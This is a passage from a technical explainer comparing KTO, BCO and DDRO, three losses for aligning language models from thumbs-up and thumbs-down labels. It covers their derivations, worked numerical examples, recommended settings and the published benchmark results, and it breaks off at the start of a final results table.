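$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - \rho_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

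The implied reward is the log ratio $\rho_\theta$ without a factor of $\beta$, which appears inside the value function $v$ instead. The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a desirable answer and $\lambda_U$ for an undesirable one. The loss for each example is $\lambda_y - v$, where the $\lambda_y$ term only keeps the loss from going negative.

### One training step

Suppose a microbatch (the group of examples that one processor handles at once) holds three prompts, each with one answer and a label. The policy and the reference model each compute the log-probability of every answer without generating any text. The log ratio for an answer is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's.

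The trainer computes the reference point from the same microbatch. It pairs each prompt with the answer to the next prompt, so a question about income tax might be paired with a soup recipe, and computes the log ratios of these mismatched pairs. If these are 1.2, −0.6 and 0.9, their average is 0.5, and all three examples share the reference point $z_0 = 0.5$.

Say the first answer is desirable and has a log ratio of 5. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda_D = 1$, its loss is

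$$1 - \sigma\big(0.1 \times (5 - 0.5)\big) = 1 - \sigma(0.45) = 0.39$$

With $\lambda_D = 2$, the loss would be 0.78 and the example's gradient would be twice as large. The table adds two undesirable answers, with $\lambda_U = 1$.

| Label | Log ratio | Log ratio minus $z_0$ | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 5 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Undesirable | 5 | 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Undesirable | −8 | −8.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

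The first two answers have the same log ratio, but the second has a higher loss because it is a bad answer that training has made more likely. The third is also a bad answer, but training has already made it less likely.

The trainer then updates the policy. Writing $z$ for $\rho_\theta(x,y) - z_0$, the gradient of one example's loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

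with a minus sign for a desirable answer and a plus sign for an undesirable one. Gradient descent therefore raises the probability of every desirable answer and lowers that of every undesirable one. The label alone decides the direction, and $z$ affects only the size of the push. For the first answer, the multiplier is $0.1 \times 0.61 \times 0.39$, or 0.024, which is just below the maximum of 0.025 at $z = 0$. On the very first step, when every log ratio is still zero, every loss is 0.5 and every answer gets the maximum.

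### Why a logistic curve

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Tversky and Kahneman's power function with the logistic function because the exponent in the power function causes numerical instability during training. Both functions are concave for gains and convex for losses.

The slope of the power function explains the instability. The derivative of $d^{0.88}$ is $0.88\,d^{-0.12}$, which grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero, and at the start of training every answer is exactly at zero. Far from zero, the slope shrinks too slowly. At a distance of 200 it is still 0.47, about half its value at a distance of 1. A desirable answer's log ratio has a ceiling because no probability exceeds 1, but an undesirable answer's log ratio can fall without limit, and the power function keeps rewarding further decreases. The logistic curve has a finite slope at the reference point and levels off on both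 sides.

DPO's curve levels off only when the preferred answer's log ratio is well above the rejected answer's. The table shows how strongly an example affects the update under each loss, leaving out the constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$. The distance is $\beta$ times how far a desirable answer is from the reference point for KTO, and $\beta$ times the preferred answer's log ratio minus the rejected answer's for DPO.

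| Distance | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.002 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.002 |
| DPO | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 |

DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong, while KTO gives such examples almost no weight. KTO's approach is better when the label is a mistake, such as an accidental thumbs-down on an excellent answer, and it also affects how the loss resolves contradictory labels. But the policy can also get an example badly wrong because the example is hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that KTO may then underfit, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. They state in the main text, without qualification, that the update vanishes at both extremes, but the proof in the current version of the paper also requires the gradient of the answer's log-probability to stay bounded.

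The value of $\beta$ determines where this flattening sets in. The push falls to 1% of its maximum when an answer is about 60 away from the reference point at $\beta = 0.1$, about 12 away at $\beta = 0.5$, and about 600 away at $\beta = 0.01$. In prospect theory's terms, a larger $\beta$ describes a person who avoids risk more among gains and seeks it more among losses.

With a very small $\beta$, the curve is nearly straight over the range that log ratios reach, so every answer gets about the same push. If all the answers are desirable, equal pushes amount to imitation, and KTO should behave like SFT. Ethayarajh and colleagues found roughly this when they ran KTO on desirable answers only. With $\beta = 0.01$, the model averaged 29.6 across six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for SFT. It averaged 31.1 with $\beta = 0.1$.

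### The reference point as a KL divergence

For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that a person judges an answer against everything the model might have written for that prompt, not just against one rejected answer. The distribution $Q$ is then the policy itself, and the reference point is the KL divergence:

$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

In principle, this is a good way to supply the missing baseline. If the policy is at the optimum of the RLHF objective, subtracting the exact KL divergence cancels $\log Z(x)$ and leaves the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward on the prompt, both divided by $\beta$. In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the KL divergence is 0.323, so answer A is $0.973 - 0.323 = 0.65$ above the reference point, which matches its reward of 1 minus the average reward of 0.35. On the second toy prompt, where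 the reference model already gave the good answer a probability of 0.8, the KL divergence is 0.05 and the good answer is only 0.08 above the reference point. The two thumbs-up marks would therefore correctly have different baselines.

Computing this exactly would require sampling from the policy on every prompt, so KTO uses the mismatched pairs instead. For a microbatch of $m$ examples the estimate is

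$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}|x_i)}\right)$$

where the last prompt takes the first answer. This costs an extra forward pass. Reusing the matched pairs would be free, but feedback data often consist of answers that someone picked for being especially good or bad, and their log ratios are too extreme to represent what the policy normally writes.

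KTO clamps the estimate at zero because a KL divergence is never negative, whereas the average over a few mismatched pairs can be. If the third log ratio in the example had been −0.9 instead of 0.9, the average would have been −0.1 and the estimate would have been zero. Clamping makes the estimate less noisy but biases it upwards. For example, two microbatches with averages of 0.5 and −0.5 would average zero without the clamp, but average 0.25 with it.

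An opposite bias can pull the estimate below the true KL divergence. The mismatched answers come from the data set, not from the policy, and the policy may learn to avoid the undesirable ones whatever the prompt, which lowers their log ratios. Because all the prompts in a microbatch share one estimate, it also can't reproduce the difference between 0.323 and 0.05 in the toy prompts. In practice $\hat z_0$ seems closer to a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted on text in general than to the baseline the theory calls for.

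Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the biased estimate partly on psychological grounds. They argue that people don't see the policy's whole distribution either, and would probably overweight answers they had recently rated, an effect Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. This argument is unconvincing because a microbatch can mix answers rated by many different people, and people don't judge an answer by comparing it with how likely an unrelated answer would have been as a reply to the same question.

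The trainer treats $\hat z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this makes training more stable. A likely reason is that the loss on an undesirable answer falls as $z_0$ rises. If gradients passed through $z_0$, the policy could reduce that loss by making unrelated answers more likely, without making the undesirable answer less likely.

Because $z_0$ is held constant, it affects only how soon an example stops influencing training. Suppose training has raised the log ratio of a desirable answer by 20, but has done the same for mismatched answers. With no reference point and $\beta = 0.1$, the desirable answer's push on the model would have dropped from 0.25 to 0.105. With $z_0 = 20$ it remains 0.25, and training continues at full strength until the answer's log ratio rises above that of the mismatched answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe this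 as forcing the model to learn what exactly makes an answer desirable. "Forcing" is too strong, since a desirable label raises the answer's probability whatever the reference point is, but raising the log ratios of all answers equally no longer weakens the push.

Developers can skip estimating $z_0$ and set it to 0 if they first run SFT on the same answers that KTO will use as desirable examples and keep the SFT model as the reference model. In that case, the estimate quickly approaches zero anyway. Otherwise, Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary.

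### Settings and software

Most people who use KTO will encounter it through TRL, an open-source library that the company Hugging Face maintains for training language models after pretraining. TRL's documentation page for the method, *KTO Trainer*, gives the same loss as the paper but somewhat different advice.

| Setting | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Start at $5\times10^{-6}$ | Default $10^{-6}$, and usually no higher at $\beta = 0.1$ |
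| $\beta$ | 0.01 to 0.1 for larger models after SFT; 0.1 to 1 for smaller models without SFT | Default 0.1 |
| Examples processed together | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| Examples per update | 8 to 128 | 16 to 128 |
| $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.33 |

According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the learning rate matters more than any other setting. They say KTO needs a higher rate than DPO because its implied rewards are smaller, and they recommend starting at ten times the usual DPO default of $5\times10^{-7}$.

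This advice conflicts with the Hugging Face library's recommendation to lower the learning rate as $\beta$ falls. The paper's preferred settings for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after SFT instead combine a low $\beta$ of 0.05 with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. Both sources allow rates between $5\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$, so it makes sense to try several values in that range.

The two minimum batch sizes have different purposes. Trainers often add up gradients from several microbatches before each update, so an update can use many examples even when each microbatch is small. But KTO estimates the reference point within a microbatch. With one example, there is no other answer to pair with the prompt, and with two, the estimate is very noisy. Hugging Face also keeps the examples in a fixed order, because the trainer prepares the mismatched pairs in advance and shuffling would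 break them up. The library offers a variant of the loss without the KL estimate, which has no such requirement.

The version 1.2 edition of Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* warned that, as of version 1.0, KTO had moved to an experimental module whose code could change at any time. It described returning KTO to the stable part of the library as a high priority. By version 1.11, KTO was back in the main package with its own command, according to Hugging Face's *TRL*. The trainer accepts both preference pairs and single labels, and splits each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example.

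### A default without loss aversion

The last row of the settings table deals with unequal numbers of labels. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

If there are ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, $\lambda_U$ stays at 1 and $\lambda_D$ rises to between 10 and 15. If 1,000 users clicked thumbs-up and 200 clicked thumbs-down, $\lambda_D$ can stay at 1 while $\lambda_U$ rises to between 3.3 and 5.

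This rule is surprising for a method named after Kahneman and Tversky, because it doesn't weight losses more heavily than gains. By default both weights are 1, so a gain counts as much as a loss of the same size. After correcting for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers, the rule gives desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. To match the loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman measured, that ratio would have to be about 0.44.

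Ethayarajh and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda_D$ with $\lambda_U$ fixed at 1, training on equal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. They measured accuracy on BigBench-Hard and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

| $\lambda_D$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.0 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 43.0 |
| BigBench-Hard | 30.5 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 45.4 | 45.3 |

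The setting nearest to human loss aversion, 0.5, had by far the worst BigBench-Hard score. Equal weights did best on both tests, and even 1.33, which the rule permits, lowered the BigBench-Hard score by 7 points. The best ratio also depends on the data. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on unbalanced samples from the three human-feedback data sets of the earlier experiment, while 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers with machine-generated ratings.

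Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that a ratio below 1 might suit a task such as preventing toxic output. That is plausible, since a maths test doesn't measure how much a bad answer annoys users. For the same reason, these results can't show whether loss-averse training would please users more.

Even with $\lambda_U$ above $\lambda_D$, KTO would only approximate loss aversion. In prospect theory, the extra weight applies to any outcome below the reference point. In KTO, the weight depends on the label, so a desirable answer gets $\lambda_D$ whether its log ratio is above or below the reference point $z_0$. The two weightings agree only once training has moved every desirable answer above the reference point and every undesirable one below it. By default, KTO takes only the reference point and the S-shaped curve from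 prospect theory.

### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues first repeated their earlier comparison on the seven Pythia and Llama models with KTO added. The data consisted of preference pairs, so they labelled each preferred answer desirable and each rejected answer undesirable, an assumption they call naive. KTO therefore used the same answers as DPO, but without the information about which ones were paired. GPT-4 again compared each model's answers with the SFT targets.

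After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO had a higher win rate than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

On the two larger Llama models, KTO alone did about as well as SFT followed by KTO, while every other method in the comparison lost quality without SFT. Models trained with DPO alone wrote much longer answers and tended to ramble or invent whole conversations, while KTO kept the average length roughly constant. Skipping SFT had mixed effects in later settings in the same paper. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored about the same on BigBench-Hard with or without it. Without the extra SFT stage, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of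 general instruction-following (16.6% against 13.0%), but a lower BigBench-Hard score (20.4 against 32.4). The two Qwen runs also used different values of $\beta$, so SFT may not explain the whole difference.

KTO might benefit from data made by splitting preference pairs, because every bad answer then has a good counterpart. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded increasing shares of the desirable answers before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Even when they discarded 90% of them, KTO beat DPO trained on all the pairs, provided they raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to make up for the imbalance.

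They also trained Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, on OpenAssistant data with only one answer kept per prompt. This removed 72% of the training data.

| Mistral-7B version | Win rate against SFT targets, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| No alignment | 52.5% ± 3.7 |
| DPO | 60.0% ± 3.7 |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2% ± 3.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1% ± 3.6 |
| Mistral's own instruction-tuned model | 62.1% ± 3.1 |

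The paper reports that KTO with one answer per prompt outperforms DPO, but the difference is 3 points and the 90% intervals overlap widely. It is safer to conclude that KTO did about as well with roughly a quarter of the data. That is still a good result for a method meant for unpaired feedback, although these labels also came from comparisons.

The human evaluation gives stronger evidence of a difference. For OpenAssistant prompts, workers at an annotation company chose between the SFT target and an answer from either the DPO model or the full-data KTO model. After dropping questions that needed specialist knowledge, Ethayarajh and colleagues had 214 comparisons for each model. The workers preferred KTO's answer to the target 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a significant difference at the 5% level. When GPT-4 judged the same two models, KTO's win rate of 65.2% was not significantly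 different from DPO's 60.0%. The workers agreed with GPT-4 on only about two thirds of individual comparisons, and nobody compared KTO's answers with DPO's directly.

Among benchmarks with fixed answers, KTO and DPO differed most on GSM8K. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a finetuned version of Mistral-7B, and trained it for one pass on UltraFeedback. The model scored 39.0 on GSM8K before this training, 40.0 after DPO and 53.5 after KTO. All the GSM8K scores from these runs are whole or half numbers, which suggests the test used a sample of 200 questions. With a sample that small, each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 13.5-point gap is unlikely to be luck, but its exact size is uncertain. KTO did worse than DPO on one test, TydiQA, which asks questions in several languages. It scored 31.2 against DPO's 36.5, a result that appears only in the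 appendix.

In all the main comparisons, every method ran at DPO's default learning rate, which probably put KTO at a disadvantage. But Ethayarajh and colleagues also took DPO's settings from the original DPO paper instead of tuning them for each model, and DPO barely changed Zephyr's scores. The results therefore show KTO matching or beating a standard DPO configuration from 2023, which is easier to beat than DPO at its best. Later tests with more tuning had more mixed results. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO mainly for binary or unbalanced feedback, and expect DPO to do better on preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

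### Taking the loss apart

Ethayarajh and colleagues also used the Zephyr model to test which parts of KTO matter, by changing one part at a time. The last column is the share of comparisons the model won on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Training after SFT | GSM8K | BigBench-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4% |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8% |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5% |
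| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6% |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1% |
| KTO with DPO's curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4% |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3% |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7% |

Fixing the reference point at zero lowered KTO's score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BigBench-Hard, and barely lowered it on AlpacaEval 2. The GSM8K drop is about the size of the sampling error. So the part of KTO that took the most theoretical justification made only a modest difference here. Even with the reference point fixed, KTO stayed well ahead of DPO.

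Changing the curve had a much larger effect. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with $\log\sigma$, the curve DPO uses, the scores fell almost exactly to DPO's level on all three tests. This suggests that KTO's lead over DPO on this model came mainly from giving little weight to examples far on the wrong side, rather than from using single labels or estimating a reference point. That would make sense if many of UltraFeedback's machine-generated ratings are wrong. But the result comes from one run on one model and one data set, and the advantage may disappear when the labels are clean.

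The model trained with the straight line scored only 6.1 on BigBench-Hard, which is odd because its other scores were close to DPO's or higher. Many of the tasks are multiple choice, so guessing would score far more than 6.1. The model had probably stopped giving its answers in a form the grader accepts. With a straight line, the loss has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering the probability of undesirable answers indefinitely. That could easily damage the model's formatting and anything else the bad answers had in common with good ones.

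The version without a reference model saves memory because it doesn't load the frozen copy. It assumes the reference model gives every possible answer the same probability, which reduces $\rho_\theta - z_0$ to the answer's log-probability minus the policy's average log-probability. This equals the log-probability plus the policy's entropy, though the paper prints a minus sign instead of the plus, apparently by mistake. This version needed $\lambda_D = 1.75$ to work well, and changing that weight to 1.5 or 2 lowered scores by several points on both GSM8K and BigBench-Hard.

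This version beat ORPO, a loss for preference pairs that also does without a reference model, on GSM8K (47.5 against 36.5) and BigBench-Hard (51.6 against 47.5). The two tied on HumanEval, a programming test, and ORPO did better on TydiQA. These results don't quite support Ethayarajh and colleagues' claim that this version strictly outperforms ORPO.

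## Training the policy as a classifier of good and bad answers

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) treats thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks as training data for an ordinary classifier. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) wanted to connect learning from single labels to DPO, a link that KTO's derivation from prospect theory does not establish. Their loss resembles a variant of KTO that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested, which used DPO's curve and scored about the same as DPO.

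A language model already outputs probabilities, so one could use them directly as the classifier's estimates. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves, does this for single tokens. A wanted token with probability $p$ adds the usual $-\log p$ to the loss, and an unwanted one adds $-\log(1-p)$. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. This doesn't work for whole answers because even an excellent answer of 200 tokens has a probability close to zero, so the classifier would classify every answer as bad.

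BCO uses the implied reward instead, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\rho_\theta(x,y)$, which compares the answer's probability with what the reference model gives it. The classifier's estimate that a user would approve of the answer is $\sigma(\hat r_\theta)$. With $D^+$ for the thumbs-up data and $D^-$ for the thumbs-down data, the standard classification loss, binary cross-entropy, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[\log\sigma(-\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big]$$

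With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with a log ratio of 5 has an implied reward of 0.5, and the classifier gives it a 62% chance of a thumbs-up. The loss is 0.47 if the user approved and 0.97 if she didn't. There is no separate classifier network, so training can raise an answer's score only by making the policy more likely to write it.

### A bound on the DPO loss

Take a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, with implied rewards $a$ and $b$. Their combined cross-entropy is

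$$\log(1+e^{-a}) + \log(1+e^{b}) = \log\big(1 + e^{-(a-b)} + \underbrace{e^{-a} + e^{b}}_{\text{error term}}\big)$$

Without the error term, the right-hand side would be $\log(1+e^{-(a-b)})$, which is the DPO loss for the pair. The error term is always positive, so the cross-entropy is larger than the DPO loss. KTO's loss can't be an upper bound on the DPO loss, because with equal weights it never exceeds 2 for a pair, while the DPO loss can grow without limit.

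The bound guarantees that if training gets the cross-entropy down to 0.1, the DPO loss on the same pairs is below 0.1 too, but a training step that lowers the cross-entropy can still raise the DPO loss. Suppose the implied rewards of the good and bad answers start at 5 and 4, and training moves both to zero. The cross-entropy falls from 4.02 to 1.39, but the DPO loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69 because the policy no longer favours the good answer. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimising an upper bound is not the same as minimising the original loss, and that the gap might affect how well the model generalises.

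The trouble in this example is that both rewards are high. DPO ignores any amount that the two have in common, while the classifier takes a high reward on a bad answer as a serious mistake. BCO's remedy is to subtract a shift $\delta$ from every implied reward before classifying:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[\log\sigma(-(\hat r_\theta - \delta))\big]$$

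The shift doesn't change $a-b$, so the DPO loss stays the same, but the error term becomes $e^{\delta-a} + e^{b-\delta}$. The product of these two exponentials is $e^{b-a}$ for every $\delta$, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The error term is therefore smallest at the midpoint, $\delta = (a+b)/2$.

| Implied rewards, good and bad | DPO loss | Cross-entropy, no shift | Cross-entropy, midpoint shift |
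|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 5 and 4 | 0.31 | 4.02 | 0.95 |
| 3 and −3 | 0.002 | 0.097 | 0.097 |

When the shift $\delta$ is at its ideal value, the midpoint, the BCO loss for the pair is $-2\log\sigma\big((a-b)/2\big)$, which is twice the DPO loss with $\beta$ cut in half. A BCO run and a DPO run at $\beta = 0.1$ may therefore differ in how strongly they keep the policy close to the reference model.

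In real feedback, most prompts have only one answer, so the midpoint for each prompt is unknown. BCO instead uses a single $\delta$, halfway between the average implied rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and smooths it over training steps with a moving average. This $\delta$ replaces the missing baseline and, like KTO's substitute, is the same for every prompt. At the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 1$, the midpoint between the best and worst answers is −0.027 on the first toy prompt and −0.365 on the second, where the reference model was already good. A shared shift would be about −0.196, which is too low for the first prompt and too high for the second.

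### When praise and complaints come from different prompts

The proof compares two answers to the same prompt. Separate sets of good and bad answers can replace these pairs only if both sets cover the same mix of prompts, which is often not the case with user feedback. The first draft of the BCO paper, from 2024, gives the example of a model that is good at writing and poor at code. Most of the praise it receives is for answers to writing prompts, and most of the complaints are about answers to coding prompts, so the policy can lower the loss by making all of its code less likely, without learning what separates good code from bad.

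The draft's solution was to reweight the thumbs-down examples. A small classifier estimates the chance of a thumbs-up from the prompt alone, and each thumbs-down example gets a weight equal to that chance divided by the chance of a thumbs-down. If users approve of 90 out of 100 writing answers and 30 out of 100 coding answers, the 10 thumbs-down examples for writing each get a weight of 9, and the 70 for coding each get a weight of 0.43. The weighted thumbs-down examples then total 90 for writing and 30 for coding, the same as the thumbs-up examples.

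This restores the balance that the proof needs, but it also makes one accidental thumbs-down on a good essay count 21 times as much as a real complaint about broken code. Complaints about code lose influence even though code is where the model most needs correcting. The 30 good coding answers still count in full.

The draft tested BCO on StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B. It reported that KTO produced a smaller gain than BCO on Anthropic-HH and failed to align StableLM at all in two settings. But its text and table gave different figures for the tests on combined data sets, and the 2025 revision drops both the reweighting and these experiments. Mismatched prompts are a real problem, but there is little evidence that reweighting helps.

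### BCO against KTO and DPO

BCO differs from KTO in its curve and reference point. It uses the same curve as DPO, so examples far on the wrong side keep their influence on training. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to anyone who wants to treat all examples equitably, but mislabelled examples can then get the most weight.

Jung and colleagues object to KTO's clamping of its reference point at zero. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the average log ratio over the reference model's own answers falls below zero. If the data look like those answers, as they roughly do after SFT, the boundary between good and bad answers should also fall below zero, but the clamp prevents this. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with KTO, the reference point collapsed to zero early on, and the policy then stayed much closer to the reference model than it did with BCO or DPO. The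 same happened with plain cross-entropy. Since plain cross-entropy differs from BCO only in having no shift, comparing the two gives fairly clean evidence that the shift matters.

For the main tests, Jung and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o compared their answers with the preferred answers in the test data. On two sets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and Capybara, KTO and plain cross-entropy beat SFT but mostly did worse than DPO, while BCO roughly matched DPO. Models trained with BCO and DPO also wrote longer answers. The 3-billion-parameter Llama averaged 417 tokens on Capybara after BCO and 323 after KTO. AI judges often favour longer answers, so length may explain some of the difference in win rates, though Jung and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to disregard it.

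The other test used HelpSteer2, whose answers carry helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. Jung and colleagues counted the top score as a thumbs-up and everything else as a thumbs-down. For DPO, they paired the two answers to each prompt and dropped ties, which left 7,221 pairs. This time BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two smaller ones. This makes sense because the labels contain information that the pairs lack. When a mediocre answer is paired with a poor one, DPO raises the mediocre answer relative to the poor one, while BCO treats both as bad.

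They also trained two instruction-tuned models on HelpSteer2 and ran standard chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 scores here include a correction for length.

| Model | Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 |
| | DPO | 8.17 | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| | KTO | 8.24 | 23.4 | 27.8 |
| | BCO | 8.32 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
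| | DPO | 8.40 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| | KTO | 8.30 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| | BCO | 8.59 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO still leads KTO on AlpacaEval 2 after correcting for length. Its lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is within the confidence intervals of about ±2 points. On Qwen, all three methods slightly lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score.

These tests probably put KTO at a disadvantage. Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, $5\times10^{-7}$ in most runs and $2\times10^{-7}$ in the main HelpSteer2 comparison, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues advise starting KTO at $5\times10^{-6}$. The class weights also look wrong. Only 39% of the HelpSteer2 labels were thumbs-up, so under KTO's weighting rule the desirable answers should get extra weight, but the appendix lists a weight of 1.58 on the undesirable ones. With that weight, desirable answers have 0.4 times the total weight of undesirable ones,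 when under the rule they should have 1 to 1.5 times. The listed weight may be an error in the write-up, but if the runs used it, the HelpSteer2 comparison isn't a fair test of KTO.

### Copying the answers people approve of

BCO inherits the Bradley-Terry model through its link to DPO. In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) aim to learn from single labels without any model of how people choose. Their target is $p^+(y|x)$, the distribution of answers that people label good. They want a statistically consistent method, meaning that the trained policy converges to this target as the amount of data grows.

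They argue that DPO lacks this property because no set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent some preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. The three score differences would have to be equal, but they also add up to zero, so each must be zero and the model predicts 50% for every comparison, however much data it is trained on. They offer no such proof for KTO, and say only that its consistency depends on whether prospect theory describes human preferences correctly.

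The cycle is a weaker argument than it seems, because single labels don't capture it any better than Bradley-Terry scores do. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, they presumably give all three a thumbs-up equally often. The distribution of approved answers is then the same as the reference model's, and a method that converges to it leaves the policy unchanged. DPO would also leave the policy unchanged, since the three answers would have equal scores.

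Consistency also depends on the target. The table lists made-up approval rates for the three toy answers. These rates average 38% over the reference model's answers. $p^-$ is the distribution of answers that people label bad.

| Answer | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Approval rate | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | $p^-/p^+$ | $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 2.37 |
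| B | 0.3 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1.32 |
| C | 0.5 | 10% | 0.13 | 0.73 | 5.52 | 0.26 |

A policy that has converged perfectly to $p^+$ still writes C 13% of the time, and users approve of 64% of its answers, compared with 90% for a policy that always writes A. Plain SFT on the thumbs-up answers also converges to $p^+$ if the model is flexible enough, with no assumption about preferences. Converging to $p^+$ is therefore not much of an advantage, and a more complicated method is only worth using if it makes good use of the bad answers.

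Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) uses them through one assumption, that the labelled answers come from the reference model and that users approve of the same fraction $t$ of them on every prompt. Then $\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-$. If the policy is the current guess at $p^+$, the matching guess at $p^-$ is whatever remains:

$$\tilde p_\theta = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}} - t\,\pi_\theta}{1-t}$$

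DDRO trains a classifier on these two guesses, which scores each answer by $\log(\pi_\theta/\tilde p_\theta)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDRO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta+\tilde p_\theta}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\left[\log\frac{\tilde p_\theta}{\pi_\theta+\tilde p_\theta}\right]$$

The best possible classifier has $\pi_\theta = p^+$ and $\tilde p_\theta = p^-$. KTO and BCO only lower the probability of bad answers, whereas DDRO fits a second distribution to them. At $t = 1/2$ the two denominators equal $2\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is fixed during training, so the term for good answers becomes the ordinary imitation loss plus a constant.

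The classifier depends on the ratio $p^-/p^+$, which has no upper limit. If the approval rate for C fell from 10% to 0.1%, the ratio would rise from 5.5 to about 490, and it is infinite for an answer that nobody approves. Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient and suppressed them by passing each example's loss through a log-sigmoid function. This flattens large losses so that the worst-fitting examples have little effect, much as KTO's curve does. They also added a KL penalty to the loss, but left it out of the gradient for stability.

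DDRO was tested on three Pythia models and the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, with labels from UltraFeedback. For all four models, DDRO scored highest on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On GSM8K, Llama scored 9.9% after DDRO, 8.2% after BCO and 5.9% after KTO. The Pythia models scored below 3% there, which is too low to compare the methods.

AlpacaEval is the only one of their five benchmarks that asks which answer a judge prefers, and KTO won it clearly.

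| AlpacaEval win rate | KTO | BCO | DDRO |
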